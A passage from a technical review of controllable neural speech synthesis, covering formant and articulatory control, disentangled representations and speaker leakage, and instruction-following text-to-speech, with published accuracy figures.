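They compared it with Praat, a program widely used in phonetics. To change formants, Praat estimates the vocal tract's filter, removes its effect from the recording to approximate the source, then moves the formants and filters the source again. The removal is imperfect, so traces of the old formants remain and clash with the new ones. The neural system was generally more accurate than Praat when changing formants and about as accurate when changing F0. Changing F0 or F1 in the neural system disturbed the other quantities more than it did in Praat, while changing F2 disturbed them less.

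### Inside HiFi-Glot

Gu, Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues (2024), in *HiFi-Glot*, put an explicit filter back into the synthesiser. The system works in five steps:

1. Software measures F0, F1, F2, F3, energy, spectral centroid and spectral tilt about 86 times per second, and the user changes whichever values they like.
2. A network converts these into 51 numbers that define a filter, plus a *latent code*, which is a further 128 numbers with no agreed meaning.
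3. A neural source-filter vocoder uses the latent code and the F0 curve to generate the excitation, the equivalent of the sound from the vocal folds.
4. The program works out the strength of the excitation and the response of the filter at each frequency, and multiplies them.
5. It converts the product back into a waveform.

The fourth step uses the source-filter model almost as Fant described it:

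*X* = *H* · *E*

*E* is the excitation, *H* the filter and *X* the speech. The filter is *all-pole*, which means that resonances alone define its shape:

*H* = *g* / FFT(*a*)

Here *g* sets the overall level, *a* is a list of coefficients, and FFT is the Fourier transform, which turns that list into one value for each frequency. The filter resonates wherever the value is close to zero, because dividing by a small number gives a large one. In the simplest example, Klatt's resonator at 500 Hz, the list is 1, −1.867 and 0.963. The size of the transform is about 0.011 at 500 Hz and 0.71 at 1500 Hz, so the filter amplifies 500 Hz about 60 times as much as 1500 Hz.

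HiFi-Glot's filter has 50 coefficients after the initial 1, enough for 25 resonances. A phonetician can stop the program, solve for the frequency and bandwidth of each resonance, and compare them with the requested formants, which isn't possible with a mel-spectrogram.

However, the user's F2 is an input to the first network, rather than a coefficient of the filter as it was in Klatt's program. The network has learned from 1,664 hours of speech which filter usually goes with such a value. Training pushes the filter towards the spectral envelope of the real recording, but the calculation doesn't guarantee a resonance at the requested frequency.

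To test accuracy, Gu and colleagues took 1,000 recordings, multiplied one quantity at a time by factors from 0.7 to 1.3 and measured the output. They made the same changes with a rebuilt version of the 2023 neural system and, where Praat supported them, with Praat. HiFi-Glot reached the requested formants more accurately than Praat whether they moved up or down. It was clearly more accurate than the older neural system when formants moved down, and about equal when they moved up.

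Twenty listeners then rated speech in which all three formants had been scaled together, as if the speaker's vocal tract had changed length. By the tube formula, a factor of 0.7 corresponds to lengthening a 17 cm vocal tract to 24 cm, and 1.3 to shortening it to 13 cm. Praat had the highest ratings when the formants were unchanged, as expected, because it only took a recording apart and put it back together, while the neural systems had to generate all the sound from a few measurements. Once the formants moved, Praat's ratings dropped quickly, and HiFi-Glot was rated highest for both quality and naturalness at every changed setting.

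All the ratings were fairly low. Gu and colleagues attribute this to the task itself, because moving every formant makes speech sound less natural however well a system does it. That is plausible at 0.7, which implies a vocal tract well outside the usual human range, but it also means the test can't show how much of the unnaturalness came from the synthesiser.

### A network that only measures

*ARIS* (Ding and Xu, 2026) returns more closely to Klatt's design. Its neural network only analyses a recording, estimating a set of values every 10 milliseconds. A fixed program with no learned parts then turns those values into sound. F1, F2 and F3 each have their own resonator, and Klatt's formulas give its constants from the frequency and bandwidth. Changing F2 therefore changes only one resonator in the calculation. Users can also set the amount of noise and the shape of the puffs of air from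 the vocal folds.

Because the network doesn't have to learn how settings affect sound, it needs far less data. An hour of speech from one speaker is enough, and training takes about two hours on a consumer graphics card.

Ding and Xu compared ARIS with KlattGrid, the formant synthesiser built into Praat, and with HiFi-Glot, which they first trained further on the same hour of speech. They scaled F0 and the formants of 60 Mandarin sentences by factors from 0.7 to 1.3. These were the typical errors, in hertz:

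| Quantity measured | ARIS | KlattGrid | HiFi-Glot |
|---|---|---|---|
| F0, when changed | about 1 | about 1 | about 5 |
| F1, when changed | 36 | 41 | 47 |
| F2, when changed | 38 | 72 | 143 |
| F3, when changed | 110 | 347 | 356 |
| Formants that should have stayed put | 6 | 12 | 23 |

Klatt aimed to match formants to within about 5 per cent, which is 115 Hz for the F2 of "beet". By that standard ARIS is accurate enough for F2, and HiFi-Glot usually isn't. ARIS also does best on independence, shown in the last row. Its range is more limited. It doesn't raise F1 far enough when the requested increase is more than 10 per cent, and all three systems struggle to raise F3 by 30 per cent.

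The designers of ARIS ran this comparison, and they suspect that an hour of speech was too little to adapt HiFi-Glot to a new voice. HiFi-Glot might do better on the kind of speech it was trained on. Neither team reports testing repeatability. ARIS, like Klatt's program, makes its breath and consonant noise from random numbers, so an experimenter would need to take the same precautions with it.

In a small listening test, ten students rated unedited copies from 0 to 100. ARIS scored higher than HiFi-Glot on Mandarin sentences (87.5 to 83.0) but lower on English ones (62.2 to 70.5). KlattGrid scored 7.0 on Mandarin and 3.6 on English, but it was running on automatic settings with no noise sources, whereas Klatt had adjusted his copies by hand. Its scores are therefore a poor guide to what formant synthesis can achieve, though they show what a phonetician gets without weeks of work. ARIS was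 weaker on consonants such as nasals and "l", and on a male voice, because Ding and Xu had chosen its starting assumptions mainly for women's voices.

### Moving the tongue instead of the formants

Formants depend on the positions of the tongue, jaw and lips, so some researchers have used those positions as the synthesiser's controls. *Coding Speech through Vocal Tract Kinematics* (Cho, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes SPARC, which represents speech as 14 numbers, 50 times per second. Twelve are the horizontal and vertical positions of six points on the lips, lower teeth and tongue, and the other two are pitch and loudness. Because recordings of these positions are scarce, SPARC estimates them from sound, using a model fitted to 75 minutes of data from sensors in one person's mouth. A neural vocoder then turns the 14 numbers and a 64-number code for the speaker's voice back into speech.

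The copies are only slightly worse than the original recordings. A speech recogniser's word error rate rose from 4.2 per cent on the originals to 5.4 per cent on the copies, and listeners' ratings fell from 4.01 to 3.82.

Cho and colleagues then edited single words. They blended the tongue movements of "lock" and "rock" in different proportions, and the recogniser's output switched from "lock" to "rock" once the blend was about four-fifths "rock". They also turned "bay" into "pay" by delaying the rise in loudness by 60 milliseconds relative to the opening of the lips, and into "may" by moving the rise 60 milliseconds earlier.

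This is close to the continuum that phoneticians made with Klatt's synthesiser, but the control is less direct. SPARC has no setting for voicing or for the soft palate, which lets air into the nose, so the vocoder has to infer both. It presumably produced an "m" because a loud sound with closed lips was usually an "m" in its training recordings.

*ARTI-6* (Lee, Foley and colleagues, 2025) uses MRI film of the vocal tract to cover the missing parts. Its six numbers describe the lips, tongue tip, tongue body, soft palate, tongue root and larynx. This set is smaller and more complete than SPARC's 14 numbers, but the word error rate was 12.5 per cent, against 4.8 per cent for SPARC. The model was also worst at estimating the soft palate and larynx, which MRI was supposed to add.

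*RT-VC* (2025) uses the same kind of coding as SPARC to convert one speaker's voice into another's in real time. SPARC needs a recording to start from, but researchers have also looked for other sources of movement. In *Teaching Machines to Speak Using Articulatory Control* (2025), Anand, Guo and colleagues trained a program to move SPARC's articulators by trial and error, rewarding it for sounding like a target syllable. It learned six syllables, and a listener correctly transcribed "please", "loot" and "cat". The attempt at "age" had one of the highest similarity scores, but the listener heard "we", so the reward was a poor guide to intelligibility.

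*Articulatory Source-Filter TTS* (Bandekar, Watanabe and Ghosh, 2026) is the most complete version so far. It starts from text and predicts pitch, energy and the positions of six articulators from phonemes. One network makes a source spectrogram from the pitch and energy, another makes a filter spectrogram from the articulator positions, and the program adds the two. In an American pronunciation of "bird", the tongue rises for the "r" and F3 drops. When the researchers flattened the tongue's movement during the vowel, F3 stayed high, as it does in accents that don't pronounce that "r". This is a single word with no listening test, but a phonetician can describe the edit in terms of anatomy and carry it out from text.

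Adding the articulators had little effect on naturalness. Listeners rated the system 3.76 on one set of sentences and 3.65 on another, compared with 3.74 and 3.77 for the same design without them. These differences are within the margin of error, though an automatic estimate of naturalness was slightly lower with the articulators on both sets. Two larger systems without articulatory control scored above 4.1. Evidence that source and filter are separate is more mixed. When Bandekar and colleagues combined one speaker's source with another's filter, the pitch clearly followed the first speaker. The formants followed the second speaker only slightly more closely than the first, with F2 correlations of 0.80 and 0.79, though two people reading the same sentence have similar formant movements.

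### Control through phonetic symbols

An approach that takes less work is to change the set of symbols used to write the network's input text. If transcripts of the training recordings use one symbol for both "uh" and "um", the synthesiser determines which one is spoken, but giving each its own symbol lets the user choose.

Tånnander, House and Edlund (2023), in *Analysis-by-synthesis*, tried this with finer distinctions in Swedish. They trained versions of Tacotron 2 on one woman's recordings, giving each version extra symbols for one kind of variation. They assigned the symbols using rules based on the neighbouring sounds, then deliberately synthesised sentences with the wrong symbol. The symbol worked as a control if a person could hear the difference.

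In the speaker's dialect, certain vowels are more open before "r", and swapping the symbols reliably swapped the vowels. The word *höna* (hen) could be made to sound like *hörna* (corner). Swapping symbols did not control the puff of breath after "p", "t" and "k", which Swedish speakers usually drop after an "s". The phoneticians heard no clear difference, and measurements of voice onset time showed none. Symbols for two kinds of "r" gave no dependable control either.

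Tånnander and colleagues suggest that a symbol becomes a control when it marks a distinction that the speaker makes consistently. They add that a symbol's failure to become a control proves little, since it can have many causes. The symbols offer a choice between categories, so no alphabet of this kind has a symbol for a voice onset time of 25 milliseconds, a value that Klatt's users could set.

### Where supervised control goes wrong

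Every supervised setting depends on the measurements used in training. Suppose a formant tracker analyses the word "beet", whose formants are at 270, 2290 and 3010 Hz, and misses the second. It will report 3010 Hz as F2, and the network will learn to associate an F2 of 3010 Hz with the sound of "beet". Klatt corrected such mistakes by hand, but HiFi-Glot's training data contain roughly 500 million sets of measurements, too many for anyone to check.

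Researchers usually test their systems with the same kind of tracker that produced the training data, which can hide the tracker's mistakes. If a network has learned those mistakes and reproduces them, its output will look correct when the tracker measures it. Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues acknowledge that they can't tell whether this favoured their results over Praat's. Articulatory systems are even further from direct measurement, because most of the articulator positions in their training data are estimates. The model that estimated the positions for Bandekar and colleagues had a correlation of about 0.77 with real sensor data for American speakers who weren't in its own training data.

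Imperfect formant labels are still much better than none. Ding and Xu retrained ARIS without formant measurements, so nothing tied the three resonators to F1, F2 and F3. On sentences, the typical F2 error rose from 38 to 360 Hz. An automatic estimate of naturalness rose slightly, from 3.04 to 3.14, so checking only the sound quality would have suggested an improvement.

Natural speech also contains few examples of one quantity changing alone. F1 and F2 move together as the tongue moves, so a network trained on speech has little data on what should happen when only one of them changes. In Wavebender GAN, Döhler Beck and colleagues let the user change one formant and used another network to move the other to a plausible value. This keeps the formants in realistic combinations, but it prevents the user from varying them independently, as a perception experiment requires.

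Pitch and voice are linked in a similar way. When Cho and colleagues gave SPARC a new speaker's code but kept the original pitch range, the share of clips that a classifier matched to the right speaker fell from 95 to 74 per cent. Artificially altered recordings can supply some of the missing combinations, as they did for pitch in Wavebender GAN, but only if a good enough way to alter them already exists. For formants, the method would have to be something like Praat, which introduces artefacts.

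These synthesisers also have parts that users can't set directly. HiFi-Glot's latent code has to supply whatever the seven measurements leave out, such as the exact texture of an "s". The network calculates the code from those same measurements, so raising F2 can alter the excitation as well as the filter. This may be one reason why its other formants drift more than those of ARIS. In Bandekar and colleagues' system, the filter network receives both the articulator positions and a rough spectrum predicted from the text, and can rely on either. That system also builds its source from random noise, so repeating an utterance exactly requires the same random numbers. ARIS has hidden parts too, including eight extra resonances that capture detail above and between the formants. Users can't set these resonances, but they can read the frequency and bandwidth of each one.

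### Still waiting for an experiment

Published perception experiments that use neural formant synthesis are hard to find. In 2023, Pérez Zarazaga and colleagues left replication of the classic categorical perception studies to future work. The newer papers measure accuracy and sound quality. Ding and Xu supply software with example continua of vowels, tones and intonation, but neither they nor Gu and colleagues report a perception experiment that used their own system.

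Laboratories still alter recordings. For *Multi-network Topology Underlying Individual Language Learning Success* (2025), a study of how people learn new sound categories, researchers needed 40 vowels with different durations and F2 between 600 and 2400 Hz, which they made by shifting the formants of natural recordings. Some of the more extreme combinations would have sounded unnatural, so they accepted vowels that deviated slightly from their planned values.

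## Can a network learn separate controls without being told what they are?

Some researchers have tried to get the network to learn the separate quantities itself, so that they don't have to rely on error-prone measurements. They want a *disentangled representation*, in which each part carries a different factor, such as pitch in one part and the speaker's identity in another. A user could then change one part without changing the rest of the voice, which would pass the independence test.

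Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, note that the field has no agreed formal definition of disentanglement. The usual idea is that changing one real factor should change one part of the representation. Speech researchers often test this by swapping a part for the same part of another recording and listening for what changes. They may also set a part to zero to see what disappears, or use a *probe*, a classifier trained to predict, for example, the speaker from the part that should hold only the words. If the probe succeeds, speaker information has leaked into that part. Probing is stricter than swapping, because a part can contain information that the rest of the system does not use.

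### What a variational autoencoder optimises

An autoencoder is a pair of networks that learn to copy their input. The encoder reduces a stretch of speech to a short list of numbers, called the latent code, and the decoder rebuilds the speech from that list. In a *variational autoencoder*, or VAE, the encoder gives each number a mean and a variance instead of an exact value, and the program draws the code at random from that range. Training maximises

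E[ln *p*(*x* | *z*)] − KL(*q*(*z* | *x*) ‖ *p*(*z*))

Here *x* is the speech and *z* the code. The first term is high when the decoder rebuilds the speech well. The second penalizes any difference between the encoder's range, *q*, and a fixed reference, *p*, which is a separate bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1 for each number in the code. If the encoder gives a number mean *m* and variance *s*², the penalty for that number is ½(*m*² + *s*² − 1 − ln *s*²).

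If the encoder gives a number mean 0 and variance 1 for every input, the penalty is zero, but the number carries no information about the speech. A mean of 2 with a standard deviation of 0.1 adds a penalty of 3.8. The network therefore uses precise values only where they improve the copy by more than they add to the penalty. The formula doesn't refer to pitch or formants, so researchers can only hope that the description of speech with the lowest penalty happens to keep them separate.

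### Ten styles that nobody labelled

At Google, Wang, Stanton and colleagues (2018) tried something simpler in *Style Tokens*. They gave Tacotron a bank of ten learned vectors, or tokens. During training, an extra network takes the recording that Tacotron is learning to reproduce and compresses it into one vector. An attention layer compares this vector with each token and produces ten weights that add up to one. Tacotron then receives the weighted sum of the tokens along with the text. The text already supplies the words, so the tokens help most if they describe how the speaker said them.

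The researchers trained the system on 147 hours of lively audiobooks by one narrator, then synthesised sentences with one token at a time to find out what each did. One token lowered the voice, another made the pitch fall and a third sped up the speech. Multiplying a token by a larger number strengthened its effect, but large multipliers could make the speech unintelligible. Negative multipliers reversed the effect, for example from fast to slow, even though training had used only positive weights.

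Some tokens mixed several qualities. A token that lowered the pitch could also slow the speech, because low pitch and slow speech tended to occur together in the recordings. This may be convenient for a director who wants a sombre reading, but a phonetician can't use such a token to study pitch. Wang and colleagues illustrate the effects with example plots but don't measure how accurately or independently the tokens work.

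The tokens were better at separating speech from noise. When 95 per cent of the training recordings had added noise or echo, ordinary Tacotron scored 1.35 out of 5 for naturalness. The version with tokens scored 4.00 when the researchers used a token that produced clean speech. The network learned this token without any labels, but a person had to listen to the tokens to find it.

### Leaving no room for the speaker

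Another approach is to make the code too small to hold everything. *AUTOVC* (Qian, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) uses this approach to convert one person's voice into another's. Its decoder rebuilds a recording from a content code and a separate description of the speaker's voice, which comes from a network trained with existing methods to recognise speakers. The content code has 64 numbers for each half-second of speech, while the spectrogram has 2,560. Because the code is so small, training pushes the encoder to leave out the speaker's voice, which the decoder can get from the description. To convert a recording, the user keeps its content code and supplies another person's voice description.

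The size has to be right. Qian and colleagues compared three sizes and trained a classifier to identify which of 40 speakers had produced each content code:

| Size of content code | Error in rebuilt speech | Speaker identified from code |
|---|---|---|
| Too narrow | 34.6 | 7.5% |
| Tuned | 8.59 | 12.0% |
| Too wide | 3.85 | 70.5% |

Guessing would be right 2.5 per cent of the time, so the tuned code may still contain some information about the speaker. However, the researchers tested the classifier on its training recordings, so some of its success could be memorisation. The "content" also includes pitch and rhythm, so AutoVC can change only the character of the voice.

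Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Unsupervised Speech Decomposition via Triple Information Bottleneck*, went on to separate pitch and rhythm as well. Their system, SpeechSplit, has three encoders:

- The rhythm encoder receives the intact spectrogram but has a very narrow output.
- The content encoder receives a spectrogram whose timing the program has scrambled by stretching and squeezing random pieces.
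- The pitch encoder receives the F0 curve, also with scrambled timing, after the program has given every speaker the same average pitch and the same amount of variation.

A label identifying the speaker goes straight to the decoder. Only the rhythm encoder has access to the true timing, so it has to use its few numbers to encode that timing. The content encoder then has to supply the speech sounds, and the pitch encoder has to supply the melody.

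Qian and colleagues tested this by swapping pitch, rhythm or voice between two people's recordings of the same sentence. Listeners heard both recordings, then a converted version, and judged whose pitch, rhythm or voice it resembled more. Usually only the swapped qualities resembled the second person's. As expected, setting the pitch input to zero made the voice a monotone, and setting the rhythm input to zero left no speech at all. When the researchers made the rhythm encoder's output too wide, swapping rhythm also changed pitch and voice, and the separate controls for those two stopped working.

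They also proved that training would separate the four factors correctly if the factors were independent and each code had exactly enough capacity for its own factor. They accept that real speech may not meet these conditions, so they adjusted the code sizes until zeroing each input removed the right quality. Conversion reduced naturalness from 4.65 for the original recordings to 3.79 when only pitch changed and 2.79 when all three qualities changed.

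SpeechSplit needs no transcripts, but it does use speaker labels and a measured F0 curve as supervision. Its pitch control sets the shape of the melody, while the speaker label determines how high the voice is overall, so a user can't directly set the pitch to exactly 200 Hz.

### Codecs with separate compartments

Ordinary codec tokens mix prosody, content, timbre and other acoustic detail. *NaturalSpeech 3* (Ju, Wang and colleagues, 2024) introduced FACodec, a codec that stores them separately. It has one codebook for prosody, two for content and three for the remaining acoustic detail, plus a single vector for the timbre of the whole recording.

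This codec gets much more supervision. Its prosody tokens must predict F0, its content tokens the phonemes, and its timbre vector the speaker, so training requires labels for all three. To keep each part from encoding information that belongs in another, training uses *gradient reversal*. For example, a classifier learns to predict F0 from the content tokens, while the encoder is adjusted to make the classifier less accurate. Training also randomly removes the detail tokens, which prevents the decoder from relying on them for words or pitch.

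Ju and colleagues tested the separation by replacing the timbre vector with another speaker's. The converted speech scored 0.86 for similarity to the target speaker on an automatic measure. When they let the codebooks use more dimensions, the score fell to 0.73 and the voice sounded like a blend of the two speakers. In another version, without gradient reversal on the detail tokens, they could hear some of the words and pitch changes in speech rebuilt from only those tokens and the timbre vector.

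Separating the qualities also made synthesis better. Without the separation, NaturalSpeech 3's word error rate rose from 1.81 to 2.49 per cent, and listeners liked its speech less. Users still can't set a number for timbre or prosody, but they can take each from a different sample recording, which VALL-E doesn't allow.

Later systems differ in how much of the separation they learn. *Exploring Disentangled Neural Speech Codecs from Self-Supervised Representations* (2025) splits the output of WavLM, a network pretrained on unlabelled speech, into content, prosody and speaker vectors. *OZSpeech* (2025) reuses FACodec's separated speech components in a faster synthesiser. *SDP-Codec* (2026) returns to an older parameter by supplying F0 explicitly, which reduces the need for its tokens to encode pitch.

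### Why a network can't find the right axes from data alone

All these systems got some help, and Locatello and colleagues proved that help is necessary. A simple case has only two factors. Suppose that speech varies only in pitch and F2, that the two are independent, and that each follows a bell curve. Let *p* and *f* be their distances from the average, measured in standard deviations. A perfectly disentangled code would consist of *p* and *f*. Now rotate the axes by 45 degrees:

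*a* = (*p* + *f*) / √2

*b* = (*p* − *f*) / √2

The new numbers *a* and *b* also have mean 0 and variance 1. Their covariance is half the difference between the variances of *p* and *f*, which is zero, so they are independent too. A plot of many recordings would form the same round cloud in either code. A decoder that first rotates the axes back would produce exactly the same speech, so no number of unlabelled recordings could show which code was the original.

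The two codes give a user different controls. In the code with sliders *a* and *b*, neither slider changes pitch alone. If one standard deviation is 30 Hz for pitch and 300 Hz for F2, raising either slider by 1 raises the pitch by 21 Hz, but *a* also raises F2 by 212 Hz and *b* lowers it by the same amount.

The theorem covers two or more independent factors, and their distributions don't have to be bell curves. The factors can always be mixed in infinitely many ways so that each resulting number depends on every factor but the distribution stays the same. A code that is disentangled under one description of the data is therefore entangled under another that fits equally well. In real speech the factors aren't independent, since children have both higher voices and higher formants than adults, but Locatello and colleagues expect a similar result for dependent factors.

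The proof assumes no particular structure in the data and no tendency in the learner to favour one description over another. Such a tendency is called an *inductive bias*. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), a follow-up to the same work, explains that real data may have structure that leads some models to the right solution. An ordinary VAE already has an inductive bias, because its encoder can give each number its own variance but can't represent correlated uncertainty between two numbers. This can give some rotations a higher training loss than others. SpeechSplit's scrambled timing is a much stronger bias, chosen by people who knew that speech has rhythm. The theorem also doesn't apply when the learner has labels, or pairs of recordings known to share a factor.

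Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple images, using six kinds of VAE and starting each from 50 different sets of random numbers. The random start and the training settings affected disentanglement more than the choice of method did, and the researchers found no way to pick out the good models without labels. The experiments used only images, but anyone who trained a batch of speech models would face the same difficulty. One of the models might have a clean pitch control, but finding it would require measurements of pitch.

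### Twenty seconds of labelled sound

In *Learning and controlling the source-filter representation of speech with a variational autoencoder*, Sadok, Leglaive and colleagues (2022) trained an ordinary VAE on about 25 hours of speech from 101 people, without transcripts or measurements, and used labels only after training. The VAE reduces the energy at 513 frequencies in each 64-millisecond frame to 16 numbers.

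The researchers then made four short sounds with Soundgen, a synthesiser based on the source-filter model, which let them set F0 and the formants exactly. Only one quantity varies in each sound. In the first, F0 varies from 85 to 310 Hz over 3.6 seconds. In the others, F1, F2 and F3 vary respectively. Together the four sounds last about 20 seconds.

The VAE encodes the first sound as a path through a 16-dimensional space. Sadok and colleagues looked for the few directions that account for at least 80 per cent of the variation along this path. This took four directions for F0, one for F1, and three each for F2 and F3. The directions for each quantity define a *subspace*, much as two directions define a flat sheet inside a room.

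The four subspaces were nearly at right angles. The dot product of two directions of length 1 is 0 if they are at right angles and 1 or −1 if they are parallel. Between different subspaces, one pair of directions had a dot product of −0.21, and all the others were within 0.13 of zero. Random directions in 16 dimensions would typically give about 0.25 or −0.25, so chance is an unlikely explanation. The same procedure found strongly correlated directions when applied directly to spectra or to a form of cepstral coefficients, so the VAE must have separated the quantities during its unlabelled training.

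To change a quantity, the program uses this formula:

*z*′ = *z* − *UU*ᵀ*z* + *U* *g*(*y*)

*z* is the original code minus the average code of the Soundgen sound, and *U* holds the directions for the chosen quantity. *UU*ᵀ*z* is the part of the code that lies in that quantity's subspace. The program replaces this part with *U* *g*(*y*), the position for the requested value *y* in hertz. The function *g* also comes from the Soundgen examples. If the user removes the F0 part without replacing it, the voice becomes a whisper, although the VAE's training data had no whispered speech.

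### How accurate were the controls?

Sadok and colleagues tested the method on 12 English vowels recorded by 100 speakers. For changes of pitch, they compared it with the WORLD vocoder and with TD-PSOLA, a form of PSOLA. The table gives average errors as percentages. In each row, the error for the quantity that changed measures accuracy, and the others measure unwanted side effects:

| Quantity changed and method | F0 | F1 | F2 | F3 |
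|---|---|---|---|---|
| F0, TD-PSOLA | 3.8 | 6.3 | 3.7 | 2.1 |
| F0, WORLD | 4.5 | 3.7 | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| F0, VAE | 0.8 | 7.2 | 3.6 | 3.8 |
| F1, VAE | 6.0 | 8.4 | 5.7 | 4.4 |
| F2, VAE | 8.5 | 8.7 | 6.2 | 5.8 |
| F3, VAE | 8.3 | 8.6 | 4.9 | 2.0 |

The VAE controlled pitch most accurately on these vowels, with an error of 0.8 per cent. Its error was the same on the voiced sounds of whole sentences, but WORLD's was only 0.3 per cent. WORLD also disturbed the formants less in both tests.

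The formant controls are less impressive. By Klatt's 5 per cent standard, only F3 is accurate enough on the vowels. Changing F2 also shifts the pitch by an average of 8.5 per cent, well over a semitone, which would spoil most perception experiments. Sadok and colleagues argue that the side effects are small compared with the range over which they moved each quantity. That is fair for F0, which they varied by 50 per cent in each direction, but they varied F3 by only 18 per cent, and doing so moved F0 and F1 by more than 8 per cent. Some of the apparent movement comes from the measuring software, since even WORLD, which leaves the envelope alone, shows an F1 error of 3.7 per cent.

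The speech also sounded worse than WORLD's, according to an automatic estimate of naturalness. The original vowels scored 2.60. After changes of pitch, WORLD's scored 2.49 and the VAE's 2.08. The researchers blame the step that turns spectrograms back into a waveform. They didn't set out to beat the conventional tools, neither of which can move formants. Their method did clearly better than an earlier way of editing the codes of a VAE. The method also worked when they trained the VAE on other recordings. With a French data set, for example, the average pitch error on the English vowels was 1.2 per cent.

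These results are consistent with the theorem. In the two-factor example, rotating the axes by 45 degrees leaves the pitch and F2 directions at right angles to each other. They no longer line up with the numbers in the code, but a few labelled sounds are enough to find them. The theorem also allows transformations that would bend these directions into tangled curves, but Sadok and colleagues found by experiment that this VAE had kept them fairly straight. Without Soundgen, the researchers could not have told which combination of the code's 16 numbers was F2.

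### How much of the speaker remains?

A voice conversion can sound good even when the content code still carries the original speaker's voice, because the decoder may ignore what has leaked. *A Comprehensive Study of Content Representations for Speech Synthesis* (Torres, Roebel and Obin, 2026) avoided this problem by giving its decoder only the content code, so any resemblance between the output and the original speaker must have come through that code.

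They then asked speaker-recognition software to match the output to the original speaker. Its error rate is 50 per cent if it can only guess and close to zero if the voice has survived. They also measured how often a classifier identified the speaker's gender correctly, where always giving the same answer would score 53 per cent, and how closely the new pitch curve followed the old one:

| Content code | Speaker error rate | Gender correct | Pitch correlation | Word errors |
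|---|---|---|---|---|
| HuBERT, full output | 1.3% | 98.7% | 0.94 | 0.5% |
| HuBERT, grouped into 256 categories | 36.1% | 78.4% | 0.41 | 2.3% |
| ContentVec | 16.3% | 91.0% | 0.88 | 0.6% |
| SpeechTokenizer, first codebook | 28.8% | 92.7% | 0.41 | 3.1% |
| Compression only, 256 codes | 15.7% | 99.2% | 0.87 | 1.1% |
| Compression plus speech recognition, 256 codes | 46.6% | 53.0% | 0.33 | 2.7% |

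Removing the speaker's voice took both a small code and training that rewarded keeping the words. ContentVec's designers built it to remove the speaker, yet its output still revealed gender 91 per cent of the time. Compression alone did no better. The decoder in this test, unlike AutoVC's, had no separate description of the speaker, so training gave no incentive to leave the voice out of the code. Training a network to recognise the words didn't remove the speaker either if the code was large. When the researchers cut such a code from 256 dimensions to 8, the error rate in recognising the speaker rose from 8.6 to 39.7 per cent.

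The cleanest codes also lost some of the words, because fast or unusual speech sometimes ended up in the wrong category. Pitch never disappeared completely, since the words of a sentence partly determine its melody. Torres and colleagues treat all their figures as lower bounds, because a better decoder might recover more from the same codes. But a decoder three times as large made little difference.

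Leakage can also run in only one direction. *Beyond Cross-Reconstruction* (2026) used probes on codecs that store speech and room acoustics in separate parts. The acoustic part contained little about the speaker, but the speech part still contained information about the room. Training had swapped acoustic parts between speakers, which penalised any trace of the speaker in them, but nothing penalised traces of the room in the speech part. Tests of the output had missed this leakage. *SDP-Codec* likewise reports that speakers can still be identified well from the prosody and residual tokens of a rival codec, MSRCodec.

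Torres and colleagues reply that separation should be judged by whether it removes the information a particular use needs removed, not by whether it is complete. Voice conversion can work with a code that keeps the original pitch curve, because users often want to keep the delivery. *FAC-FACodec* (2025) changes a foreign accent by editing FACodec's content codes while leaving prosody and timbre fixed. For that purpose, some speaker information in the content codes may do no harm.

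Hiding a speaker's identity requires cleaner separation. The mathematical privacy guarantee in *DP-VOXLET* (2026) holds only if the content code contains no information about the speaker. Its experiments suggest that very little leaks in practice, but the guarantee does not cover any that does. Perception experiments also require clean separation, because even a small side effect can confound the result if it grows steadily along the continuum.

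## Does describing a voice in words give the control back?

Instruction-following synthesisers take the text and a description of the voice in ordinary language. A user can ask for the voice of a nervous applicant in an interview, or for slightly faster speech. PromptTTS worked this way in 2022, and commercial systems from OpenAI, Google and ElevenLabs now do too. Users don't need to know what a formant is, and they can ask for qualities that earlier synthesisers had no setting for.

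### How a synthesiser learns what "high" means

The network needs recordings paired with descriptions, and few recordings come with one. *InstructTTSEval* (Huang, Tu and colleagues, 2025) surveys how researchers have produced the descriptions. For PromptTTS, people labelled each recording with a few categories, and a language model turned the labels into sentences. Some later projects used classifiers instead of people, which made far larger collections possible. Parler-TTS (2024) learned from tens of thousands of hours of automatically labelled speech.

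Suppose a woman's voice averages 210 Hz in one recording. Software labels it "high", and a language model writes "A woman speaks in a high voice". The synthesiser receives that sentence and the transcript, and training adjusts it until it can reproduce the recording. It learns which sounds tend to go with "high", but its input no longer includes the 210 Hz figure. If five equal levels covered the 80 to 300 Hz range of ordinary speech, each would span 44 Hz, and every pitch within a level would get the same description.

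Some descriptions are guesses, written without access to the audio. For *FlexiVoice*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write instructions for 4,316 hours of speech this way. It worked from transcripts, video titles and tags, or from the names of video-game characters whose personalities it recognised.

A system trained this way often follows the text instead of the instruction. When Chen and colleagues asked four older open systems to read a sentence in an emotion that clashed with its words, such as a happy reading of sad news, the systems produced the requested emotion only 12 to 18 per cent of the time. FlexiVoice therefore had further training on conflicts of this kind. It generated several versions of each sentence, and two other networks scored them, one for the requested emotion (*r*ₑ) and one for whether the voice still belonged to the right speaker (*r*ₛ). Training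 then made versions with a high combined score more likely:

*A* = (*r*ₑ − mean *r*ₑ) / sd *r*ₑ + (*r*ₛ − mean *r*ₛ) / sd *r*ₛ

The means and standard deviations (sd) are for all the versions of that sentence. After this and a further stage of training on more complex instructions, FlexiVoice produced the requested emotion 89.4 per cent of the time in English, as measured by the same emotion classifier that had provided the training scores. On neutral Chinese sentences, the classifier detected the intended emotion in 61.6 per cent of real recordings and 99.8 per cent of FlexiVoice's output, so the system had probably learned to exaggerate whatever the classifier responds to.

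*TTSonic* (2026) describes a system that first writes a short plan of the delivery:

*p*(*c*, *s* | *i*, *y*) = *p*(*c* | *i*, *y*) · *p*(*s* | *i*, *y*, *c*)

Here *i* is the instruction, *y* the text, *c* the plan and *s* the speech tokens. The plan consists of text labels, so a person can read it before the system produces speech. This restores a readable intermediate stage like DECtalk's, although nothing guarantees that the speech will follow the plan.

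### How much is "slightly"?

In FastSpeech 2, a user who wants faster speech can multiply every duration by 0.9, and the sentence becomes 10 per cent shorter. A written description such as "slightly faster" doesn't specify an amount, or even what the speech should be faster than. At best, a user can hope that "slightly", "very" and "extremely" fast produce increasingly fast speech.

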